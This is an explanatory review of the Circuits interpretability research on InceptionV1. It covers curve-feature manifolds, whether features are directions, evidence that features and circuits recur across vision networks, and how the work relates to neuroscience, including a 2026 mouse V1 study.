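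$$x \approx \sum_{g\ \text{active}} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ is a block of up to 16 directions and $z_g$ is a short list of numbers. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The way it points says which version of the feature is present, such as a curve's orientation. The penalty counts active blocks and doesn't care how many numbers inside a block are in use.

In mixed3b, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation. As Fel and colleagues rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ traced a closed loop. They broke this loop down into waves of different frequencies:

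$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(p_\omega \cos \omega\theta + q_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

The wave with $\omega = 1$ repeats once per full turn and accounted for 59% of the variance. The waves that repeat twice and three times per turn accounted for 18% and 12%. Any data, even noise, can be broken down into waves, so Fel and colleagues ran a control. They kept the first wave, replaced the rest with random noise of the same energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third waves then accounted for only 0.04% each, so the original ones come from the network.

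This rules out noise, but a set of separate curve detectors would also produce such a loop. Suppose each detector $j$ responds as $\max(0, \cos(\theta - \theta_j))$, a single bump around its preferred orientation. As the curve rotates, their combined responses trace a closed loop, with 84% of the variance in the first harmonic and 15% in the second. Narrower bumps put more of the variance in higher harmonics. The Circuits team had already published tuning curves with bumps of this kind, so the loop alone can't distinguish one continuous feature from ten detectors that each cover part of the range of orientations.

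The main argument for the loop is then that it gives a shorter description. Describing an input requires listing the active dictionary entries. If the dictionary has 4,096 blocks of three directions each, and eight blocks are active, listing those blocks takes about 81 bits, compared with about 247 bits for listing the 24 active directions individually among 12,288. A full comparison also has to count the numbers inside each block and the reconstruction error against this saving.

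Fel and colleagues did this accounting for DINOv3, a recent vision transformer trained without labels, not for InceptionV1. With one version of their method, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. With another, which constrained the directions less, the best block size was between one and three, close to ordinary single directions. They noted that description lengths differed little near the best size and that only the general trend was reliable.

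A loop also makes features hard to count. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of increasingly narrow features covered the circle. In a simulation with one such manifold among many ordinary features, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features, because most of the other entries were used on the manifold. The curve detectors that fill the gaps in mixed3b could partly be a product of the same process, in which case a larger dictionary would find more of them.

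Michaud and colleagues did not settle whether this happens in real networks. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, adding features soon stopped improving the autoencoders. Curve responses vary in strength as well as orientation, so this milder case may be more realistic.

### Does a feature have to be a direction?

Researchers now call the idea that networks represent features as directions the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the popularity of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, including Olah. Two years later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that their definition had run two claims together. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense:

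$$r(A \text{ and } B) = r(A) + r(B), \qquad r(s \cdot A) = s\, r(A)$$

Here $r$ is the representation of a feature and $s$ is its intensity. Olah thought the second claim mattered much more. Without it, researchers would have to reconsider how to think about weights at all. The Circuits team's method for reading a connection between two directions also depends on this claim, because the method adds up the contributions of individual neurons.

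The loop of curves can satisfy both equations. Strengthening a curve moves the point straight outwards from zero, and rotating the curve moves the point around the loop. Each orientation still has its own direction, so a researcher can study a particular orientation much as before. But there are infinitely many such directions, and none is special in the loop itself. In InceptionV1, the directions of individual neurons are special because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. That may be one reason looking at neurons worked as well as it did for curves.

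*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on the correct version of this hypothesis, and suggests that some features encode a value, such as a coordinate, by their position along a direction. Doubling the activation would then change the value instead of making the feature more intense, which would break the scaling rule. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends one-dimensional features. It rebuilds curved structures from small sets of these features, using only how strongly each is active, and concludes that finding a manifold doesn't refute the idea that one-dimensional features are basic. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the block method, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable" in *the world inside neural networks*. Both can be right, because a curved structure exists whether it is described as a single curve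 or as a combination of one-dimensional features.

Recent tests on vision models have given less support to the idea that features are represented as simple directions. The usual evidence for this idea is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts some property of the image. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows that this test is too easy because even random features allow accurate probes if there are enough of them. In six pretrained vision transformers, the paper finds more structure than random features would have, but much less than there would be if the probed properties dominated the representation.

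*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether the direction for a concept stays the same across very different kinds of images. In models trained on labelled categories, as InceptionV1 was, directions that worked within one kind of image failed to carry over to others. They carried over better in CLIP-style models, which learn from images paired with text. InceptionV1's curve detectors seem to carry over better than this result would suggest, since the same neurons respond to curves in photographs and in plain drawings. But curves are simple shapes, and the result may apply more to the concepts of later layers, where the team had explained about a quarter of the neurons.

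The first claim of *Zoom In* was about directions, although the team mostly worked with neurons. Gorton's results support treating features as directions rather than single neurons, at least for the missing curve detectors. The claim also calls features the "fundamental unit" of networks, which is harder to defend because it requires some agreement on what counts as one feature. For curves in mixed3b, the Circuits team counted ten features, a sparse autoencoder finds more, and the block method finds one. Until researchers know which of these the later layers depend on, a figure such as 3,000 out of 10,000 measures how many neurons people have explained, not the share of the network's features they have found.

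## Do the same features and circuits form in other networks?

All the features described so far come from InceptionV1, a network built in 2014. Few people need an explanation of that network for its own sake, so the value of the Circuits thread depends a good deal on whether other networks contain the same features and circuits. The team's universality claim is that "analogous" features and circuits form in different networks. "Analogous" can be read in several ways, and most of the evidence supports only the weaker readings.

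### What counts as the same feature

On the weakest reading, features merely look alike. Neurons in two networks have similar feature visualizations, or the same kinds of photographs excite them, and a researcher can check this by looking at pictures. A stronger reading is that the two neurons respond in the same way to every image $x$, apart from a difference in scale:

$$a^{A}_{i}(x) \approx c\; a^{B}_{i'}(x)$$

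Here $i$ is a neuron in network $A$ and $i'$ is its counterpart in network $B$. The strongest reading is about circuits, and it adds that the weights between matched neurons agree too. If $j$ is a neuron in the next layer, $j'$ its counterpart and $p$ a position in the filter's window, then

$$W^{A}_{p,i,j} \approx k\; W^{B}_{p,i',j'}$$

Olah and colleagues argued that a high correlation between two neurons isn't enough to show that they detect the same feature. For example, a detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated but differ in important ways. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that of 1,000 image patches, 40 show a dog's furry body and 10 show other fur. The fur detector fires on all 50 of these patches, and the dog detector fires only on the 40 that show dogs. If each neuron outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, their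 correlation is 0.89, even though the fur detector doesn't distinguish dogs from other furry things, such as rugs.

To separate the two neurons, a researcher needs images that show fur without a dog or a dog without fur, such as a rug or a shaved poodle, or stimuli made for the test, rather than more photographs of the same kind. For circuits, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to find analogous features across several layers of several models, then show that the same weight structure connects them in each. In practice, the filters differ in size and the layers don't line up, so researchers can usually compare only the pattern of excitation and inhibition.

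### The evidence from 2020 and 2021

Researchers already agreed that different vision networks learn similar edge detectors in their first layer, small striped patches called Gabor filters. They did not know how far beyond that layer the similarity goes. *Zoom In* showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and the much deeper ResNetV2-50 alongside those from InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in models trained on the scene dataset Places365, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

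The Circuits team called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet put enough work into comparing models. They suspected that universality was true but couldn't say whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule. Side-by-side pictures support the weakest reading of universality, that features in different networks look alike. It would help to know which features the team had looked for in other networks and failed to find.

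The evidence for high-low frequency detectors became better in 2021. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives their location in four networks, as the index of the layer divided by the number of layers:

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | 29% |
| ResNetV2-50 | an early residual block | 29% |

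In each network, the detectors are single neurons and form a family that covers all orientations. The comparison does not include VGG19. The detectors appear at strikingly similar depths, but the agreement is a little less precise than it looks. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so moving the detectors by one layer would change AlexNet's depth figure by 12 percentage points or more.

The team also factorised the weights leading into these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, it found one factor for fine texture and one for coarse, with nearly opposite patterns of excitation and inhibition. This is the thread's best evidence that circuits recur, since the networks appear to build the feature in the same way. But it covers only one family of neurons and one step between layers, and the team chose the neurons by first recognising them as high-low frequency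 detectors. Entezari and Bair separately found such units in AlexNet, so the team is unlikely to have read its own expectations into the pictures.

*Curve Detectors* announced three articles on this family of neurons, covering their behaviour, their circuits and a comparison across models. *Curve Circuits* was the second, but the comparison never appeared in the thread. The team measured InceptionV1's curve detectors in great detail, but the thread has no matching set of tuning curves for another network such as VGG19.

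### Branches and stripes

In its last two articles, the team looked for recurring structure on a larger scale. To train AlexNet on two graphics processors, its designers had split the first two layers into two branches that exchange no information until after the second layer. They noticed that black-and-white Gabor filters had formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. *Branch Specialization* reports that this happens consistently when AlexNet is retrained, and that it also happens in other architectures with split early layers and when the training data is Places instead of ImageNet.

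InceptionV1's later layers are divided into branches, some of which are very specialised. All nine neurons in mixed3a that contrast black and white with colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If features were distributed at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 400 million. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons (including those for circles and spirals) are in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons, and the chance of that would be below 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. These figures assume that each neuron's branch is independent of the others', which isn't true. Curve detectors share most of their inputs, so whatever causes one to form in a branch will probably cause the others to form there too.

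Voss and colleagues doubted that the larger filters in the 5×5 branches could alone explain the specialisation, because mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with similar features, yet the 5×5 branch specialises in colour in mixed3a and in curves in mixed3b.

"Branch Specialization" also suggests that branches only bring out a division that exists anyway. To test this, the researchers took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and ignored their signs. They then applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The largest pattern separated colour from black and white, whether the network had been trained on ImageNet or Places365, and the next seemed to be spatial frequency. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency, which is what happened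 in a small ImageNet model with four branches.

This evidence concerns weights, so it bears on circuits as well as on how features look. But the good evidence comes from the layers closest to the input. The team had the impression that branches for curves are common in other networks, but it had carefully studied only the one in mixed3b. In AlexNet's later layers, it couldn't tell specialisation from noise. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* later found similar features in branches with the same filter size from mixed4a to mixed4e, which extends the pattern to deeper layers, but only within InceptionV1.

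The horizontal stripes described in *Weight Banding* appear in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in that of AlexNet. The first three networks pool their activations over positions before the final layers. AlexNet instead connects its last convolutional layer directly to a layer that can treat each position differently, and that layer's weights vary strongly with height in the image. This gives AlexNet another way to preserve information about vertical position, which fits the team's explanation of the stripes.

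One experiment fits this explanation less well. When Petrov and colleagues averaged only along each row of a simplified network, which preserved vertical position, the stripes vanished from the last layer but, to the team's surprise, were still clear in the layer before it. Still, stripes show that a missing structure can have an understandable cause. Nobody had an equally specific account of which architectures should lack particular features, and without one, it is too easy to explain away every missing feature.

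### Four copies of one network

The most discouraging measurements of universality predate the thread by more than four years. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose responses were most correlated with its own across images and positions.

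| Layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

Networks with the same design and the same data should be the easiest to match. The best pairs of neurons matched nearly perfectly, but most neurons in the middle of the network had no close counterpart. Measuring mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

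A neuron without a partner may still represent a feature that the other network has. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons for faces where another uses five, which would make a one-to-one pairing impossible. They therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough to predict one neuron reasonably well in conv1, and 2.5 in conv2. So small groups of neurons often represent the same features even when the individual neurons differ. This agrees with Gorton's later finding that some of InceptionV1's curve features exist only as combinations of neurons.

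Combinations of neurons helped much less in the deeper layers. In conv1, the prediction error fell from 0.52 under the heaviest penalty to 0.16 at best. In conv4 it fell only from 0.49 to 0.42. Li and colleagues did not know why, but thought the predictor might have been poorly trained. If that wasn't the cause, then much of what these layers represent differs between networks, even when directions are compared instead of neurons.

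The positive results suggest that features in different networks do more than look alike, but they don't show that the features respond alike to all images. Correlation compares neurons' responses across a whole dataset, not just on the images that activate them most, but it can't distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector if fur and dogs always appear together in ImageNet.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

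*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended this kind of matching to networks with different designs and training. Dravid and others compared three versions of ResNet50 (one trained on labels, one without labels and one on images paired with text), two vision transformers, and three generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which produce images. They had a GAN generate 1,600 pictures and fed these to the other models. They kept a pair of neurons, from any layers, if each was among the other's five closest matches by correlation. A GAN neuron counted as shared if it had such a partner in every other model.

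The team typically had around 50 concepts left after merging near-duplicates. It built its ImageNet dictionaries one category at a time, so the figure doesn't cover all of vision. The list for pictures of the tench, a fish that often appears in an angler's arms, includes hands, heads, shirts, contours and shading. These concepts recur in both convolutional networks and transformers, which is much broader evidence than the thread had. But 50 is small compared with the thousands of neurons in a typical vision model.

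The neurons in each pair had to be each other's best available match, but the definition sets no minimum correlation, so they could be weakly correlated. In the team's example of what can go wrong, the GAN and a ResNet50 both activated the "tongue" concept for a photograph of a dog, where a tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible. Both neurons may respond to the surroundings in which tongues occur. This is the same as the fur problem, except that the two networks might share the wrong feature.

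The team could partly check for this by starting from several random inputs to the GAN and adjusting each one until the GAN's neuron matched its partner's activation on a chosen image. For one concept that could have been either "hat" or "red", the resulting images showed it was "red". This check brings the evidence closer to matching responses, but researchers would have to repeat it for every concept.

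Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for shared directions instead of shared neurons. They trained a single dictionary on the final layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, which learned without labels, SigLIP, which learned from images with text, and a classifier trained on ImageNet. At each step, the method encodes the activations $A^{(i)}$ of one randomly chosen model as a short list of concepts, $\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})$, and has to reconstruct the activations of all three models from that list:

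$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F$$

Each $D^{(j)}$ maps the shared concepts to directions in model $j$. The concepts ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and faces in crowds. Concepts shared by more of the models tended to matter more for reconstructing the activations. A negative result was that DINOv2 had features the other two models lacked.

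The loss rewards any concept in one model that helps predict another model's activations, so a fur direction in one and a dog direction in the other could share a single entry. Thasarathan and colleagues could look for such cases by synthesising, for each model, an image that activates the shared concept. If the images differ, the models have correlated features rather than the same feature.

Neither of these studies compares weights. Because of the line-to-curve circuit in a vision transformer, described earlier, curve detection is the best example of a circuit that may form in completely different architectures. Researchers would still need to test both sets of detectors on the same drawn curves and compare the pattern of connections step by step.

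### Networks that play games

All these networks learned from photographs or similar images, but the universality claim also covers different tasks. Olah, one of the thread's authors, gave a counterexample in the June 2020 talk, noting that networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. They studied a convolutional network that had learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but uses only a handful of visual patterns. The network had clear features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws in the third of its five convolutional layers,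 but its low-level features seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colour.

To test the hypothesis, the team trained two networks on each of several different numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated how interpretable eight features of each network were. The table shows averages of the published figures for some of these level counts.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
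|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the ratings are noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven". When they varied the game's graphics to make the images more diverse, feature visualization still produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. They suspected that diversity matters only if the task requires the network to cope with it, and CoinRun could still be solved with simple visual shortcuts.

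If the hypothesis is roughly right, universality holds for networks that need to handle varied natural images, and curve detectors depend as much on the photographs as on the networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* similarly concedes that one could imagine an artificial dataset on which the detectors would not form.

### What became of the periodic table

In the June 2020 talk, Olah listed the hoped-for "periodic table" of visual features as an open question, and the thread ended without producing one. The later studies produced dictionaries of concepts instead. Those in *Rosetta Neurons* number the concepts but don't name or order them. The dictionary from Thasarathan and colleagues covers three models, and a fourth would need its own encoder and decoder before anyone could look up its features.

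A follow-up suggests that a finished table may not be possible, at least not one made of neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted shared neurons in transformers of increasing size, this time keeping only pairs that were each other's single closest match. In vision models with between about 40,000 and 600,000 neurons, the number of shared neurons $R$ grew with the total number $N$ as

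$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, a network with 15 times as many neurons has about 5 times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls to a third of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the result. The 2023 method had not worked on diffusion models, which normally turn noise into an image over many steps, but the new study found matches using diffusion models that need only one step.

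Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to competition between features for neurons. The features that most reduce a network's errors get largely dedicated neurons, and these features recur in other networks. The remaining features share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. Consistent with this, the neurons that recur across networks became more selective as networks grew, while the others remained less selective. On this account, larger networks would keep adding entries to the table, but most of their neurons would still not be in it.

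The evidence roughly fits an intermediate possibility that Olah and colleagues had allowed for, in which some lessons carry over to new models and researchers have to learn others from scratch. Researchers studying an unfamiliar image classifier can reasonably expect to find detectors for edges and colour contrasts in the first layer, and for curves and high-low frequency boundaries soon after. In the middle layers, they have to start almost from the beginning, even if the network is a retrained copy of one that somebody has already explained.

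## What did the work take from neuroscience, and what did neuroscientists make of it?

If artificial networks with different designs learn some of the same early features, an animal's visual system might contain them too. The Circuits team had a practical interest in this possibility because many of its methods came from research on animal vision. Three of the seven arguments about curve detectors use what Olah and colleagues called classic methods from visual neuroscience: collecting natural images that excite a cell, drawing artificial stimuli, and plotting tuning curves. They thought the seven arguments together met neuroscience's standards of evidence, as far as they understood those standards.

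### What the team borrowed

The best-known example of this kind of work is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex, which "Zoom In" cites. They described "simple cells," which respond to an edge with a particular orientation in a particular place, and "complex cells," which also prefer one orientation but tolerate shifts in the edge's position. Experimenters find such preferences by varying one property of a stimulus at a time and recording how the response changes. The Circuits team did the same with InceptionV1, using drawn curves as the stimuli.

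The team also compared its curve detectors with cells in area V4 of the macaque's visual system. "Zoom In" cites two studies of V4. In 2001, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor described cells tuned to the shape of an object's boundary at a particular position. In 2019, Jiang, Li and Tang reported separate clusters of cells for orientation, curvature and corners. The comparison is encouraging, but it mostly shows that people describe the two kinds of neuron in similar words. A stricter test would present the same drawings to both and check whether those that most excite a V4 cell also most excite its counterpart in InceptionV1.

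Neuroscientists also criticised the work before it was published, and the team thanked them for pointing out weaknesses in its methods. In 2019, the vision scientist Brian Wandell objected that the team wasn't using tuning curves and stressed the importance of families of neurons. One tuning curve shows how quickly a neuron's response falls as a curve rotates, but only the tuning curves for a whole family show whether another neuron responds in its place. Olah had already noticed the curve family and made some early tuning curves in 2018, so Wandell probably changed how much the team relied on this evidence rather than giving it the idea. Olah and colleagues thought his advice had made their work much stronger.

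### Why Olah thought brains were harder

In March 2021, Olah published a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), about why it should be easier to understand an artificial network than a brain. Olah admitted to knowing little about neuroscience, but thought that interpretability researchers should exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". The note lists six:

| | Brain | Artificial network |
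|---|---|---|
| Recording | Some of the cells, a limited number of stimuli, noisy responses | Every neuron, millions of stimuli, no noise |
| Connections | Mapping them is a major undertaking, and the map would lack their strengths | Every weight is known |
| Neurons to study in early vision | About 150 million in the human primary visual cortex | About 1,000 in InceptionV1 |
| Finding causes | Hard to separate from correlates | Feature visualization |
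| Intervening | Switching cells on or off with light | Removing any neuron or editing any weight |
| Repeating the work | Every brain differs, and researchers soon lose access to a cell | Everyone can study the same copy |

The third advantage comes partly from a convolutional network applying the same filter at every position. Olah estimated that this often cuts the number of different neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. In InceptionV1, that is true only of the first layer, which has 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, while mixed3b has 784. Over the first five layers, counting every position separately would give about 2.2 million neurons instead of 1,056, a factor of roughly 2,000. This is still a large reduction, and it is why a few people could look at every neuron.

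The last advantage let researchers build on each other's work. Olah's collaborators all knew that neuron 4c:447 detects cars, and when a colleague elsewhere posted an image made with InceptionV1, Olah could tell by looking at it which neurons the colleague had used. He also saw a moral advantage, because researchers don't have to weigh an experiment's value against an animal's suffering.

These advantages make it easier to collect data or run experiments, but they don't guarantee that anyone will understand the results. Some neuroscientists had already argued that even complete access might not be enough for understanding.

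### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it started up three video games. They knew every connection and could record every transistor. The methods, if they worked, should have revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

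The results looked much like results from real brains, but they were little help in understanding the chip:

- Removing transistors one at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. That leaves 385 transistors that only some of the games needed. It would be easy to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", but these transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and have nothing to do with a particular game.
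- Some transistors had strong tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording showed was directly related to that brightness.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation, which the Circuits team later used on the weights of high-low frequency detectors, found components that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. These signals are real, but they say little about how the chip processes information.

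*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, an article about the limits of explaining behaviour by studying neurons, calls this result "sobering". The result is a serious warning for anyone trying to identify a neuron's function from its tuning curve or from the damage caused by removing it.

The Circuits team could answer part of this objection. Jonas and Kording mostly watched the chip start up and couldn't control its input in much detail. A transistor could therefore seem tuned to brightness just because its activity and the brightness both changed as the game went on. The Circuits team could rotate a drawn curve and keep everything else the same. It could also check its conclusions from the responses against feature visualizations and the weights.

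Jonas and Kording also discussed a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is to describe its inputs, outputs and workings accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. The hand-written curve detectors come close to that standard for drawings, though not for photographs. For most of the other neurons that Olah considered well understood, nobody attempted a replacement, so the warning applies more strongly to them.

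A second difficulty is knowing which parts to describe. An electrical engineer thinks of the chip in terms of adders and registers, each made of many transistors. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that describing every such module and the wiring might satisfy an engineer, but that nobody knows what the brain's modules are. InceptionV1 has the same problem, because a feature may be spread over several neurons.

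Jonas and Kording wanted researchers to test their methods on systems whose workings they already know. The hand-written curve network would be a good candidate. Someone could shuffle its neurons, remove their labels, and give the weights to people who have never seen the program that produced them. If those people recovered the program's steps, that would be evidence that the Circuits team's methods find the right explanation rather than just a plausible one.

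### Does a trained network have a short explanation?

A different objection is that there may be no explanation short enough for people to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand this code and can teach it to students. After training, though, the network's millions of weights contain a great deal of information about the world.

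Much of that information has no shorter form. Lillicrap and Kording gave the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and often held by children or clowns. No general principle implies these facts, so a person or a network has to learn them one by one. They also compared tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to be unbeatable, with Go, where nobody knows a short set of rules for playing well. However many rules a Go player writes down, the ones left out still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

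Lillicrap and Kording thought object recognition was more like Go. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions. The two therefore advised neuroscientists to study how the brain develops and learns, which may follow fairly simple rules, instead of trying to describe the resulting connections.

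The curve circuit is a partial counterexample, because its symmetry let the team replace it with a short program. Lillicrap and Kording had said that a useful description of trained networks would let people write a powerful network without training it. The hand-written circuit does this for drawn curves. But curves are a favourable case because they are geometrically regular. The differences between a hundred kinds of dog are less regular, so the later layers may have far less repetition to exploit.

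An explanation may not have to be short. People understand large computer programs one function at a time. In a 2022 essay for the Transformer Circuits Thread, a later series that mostly studies language models, Olah argued that researchers must break activations down into pieces they can understand independently. If they can, even a very long explanation could be useful. Lillicrap and Kording's worry remains if the pieces interact too much, or if thousands of small weights matter together.

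They accepted that people might one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and considered this far easier than understanding a human brain, although they allowed that brains might have some helpful properties, such as strong modularity. Researchers can also study both learning and its results. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, but could explain how mechanisms develop during training. The Circuits team had combined the two when it retrained networks to explain the horizontal stripes in their weights.

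### One neuron or a whole population?

The third objection is that a neuron's preferred stimulus can be misleading if the network stores information in the combined activity of many neurons. A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose two curve detectors prefer orientations of 0 and 90 degrees, and a curve has strength $s$ and orientation $\theta$ between those two. Their responses are

$$a = s\cos\theta, \qquad b = s\sin\theta$$

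If the first neuron's response is 0.5, this could mean a faint curve ($s = 0.5$) at exactly 0 degrees or a clear curve ($s = 1$) at 60 degrees. Nobody can tell which from this neuron alone. The second neuron settles it, because its response is 0 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. Together, the two responses give both properties of the curve:

$$s = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}, \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{b}{a}$$

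Here each neuron still has a sensible label, but in other networks such labels may be useless. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers can describe what all the neurons are doing, but a list of each neuron's preferences could easily hide this. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) contrasts circuit analysis, which works up from individual parts, with a "Hopfieldian" view, which starts from the activity of whole populations.

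The Circuits team had already allowed for populations of neurons by defining features as directions and studying curve detectors as a family. A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum from the whole family, so it can use information that no single detector carries.

In practice, though, the team mostly catalogued single neurons. Gorton later found curve features that the catalogue had missed, so the objection was partly right on this point.

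### What the two fields have offered each other since

By 2024, researchers were proposing that neuroscientists and AI researchers borrow from each other. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers face many of the same problems, since both study systems that have huge numbers of parts and weren't designed to be easy to understand. It recommends that AI researchers borrow more of the tools neuroscientists have built over decades to study single neurons and populations of neurons.

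*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) describes how neuroscientists could benefit in return. Researchers can change the internal parts of models that turn brain activity into speech, and so test ideas about computation that would be hard to test in a living brain. The paper notes that such models are not meant to copy biology exactly. A result about the model therefore suggests what to look for in the brain, but researchers still have to check it there.

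There are also small signs that the Circuits thread itself reached neuroscientists. The opening essay by Olah and colleagues is among the readings for a neuroscience and psychology course at Princeton. More importantly, experiments have since lent some support to one of the thread's suggestions about biology.

### A prediction about the brain

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wondered whether artificial networks could predict features that nobody knew about but biologists could then find in animals. They wrote that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

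In February 2026, Ding and colleagues published a study of the mouse's primary visual cortex, or V1, in *Nature Neuroscience*. They used a method called an "inception loop". Despite the name, it has nothing to do with InceptionV1. It works as follows:

1. On the first day, the researchers show a mouse 5,100 photographs and record the activity of thousands of its neurons.
2. Overnight, they train small convolutional networks to predict how each neuron responds to any image. These networks serve as a "digital twin" of the neurons, and the researchers use them to synthesise new images that should excite particular neurons.
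3. On the second day, they show those images to the same mouse and record the same neurons again.

The digital twins were fairly accurate. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

For each neuron, Ding and colleagues first synthesised the single image that excited the model neuron most. They then searched for 20 images that differed as much as possible but still produced at least 85% of that response. They did this by minimising

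$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\Big(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\Big)\;-\;\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the response to the best image, and $d$ is the distance between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term penalises any image that excites the neuron too little. The second rewards the set for keeping even its two most similar images apart. The Circuits team had used a similar idea to check whether a neuron responds to more than one kind of stimulus.

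### Two-part cells in mice

The 20 images for a typical simple cell should all look the same, and those for a complex cell should show the same stripes in different positions. Many of the mouse neurons fitted neither description. The image had to contain a fixed pattern in one part of the area they responded to, but the other part could contain any piece of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues called these neurons "bipartite".

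The second-day recordings confirmed that these images excite the real neurons:

| Images shown to the mice | Average response |
|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% of the response to the best image |
| A fixed pattern in one part, texture in the other | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Texture in both parts | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| The best image, altered in random directions | 55% of the response to the varied images |

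Both parts matter in the living animal, since hiding the fixed pattern reduced the response to 74% and hiding the texture reduced it to 33%. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah had worried that the synthesised images in earlier experiments of this kind might contain things that excite the artificial model but that the biological neuron doesn't need. Removing or replacing parts of the image shown to a live mouse is a good way to check, so these tests partly answer that doubt.

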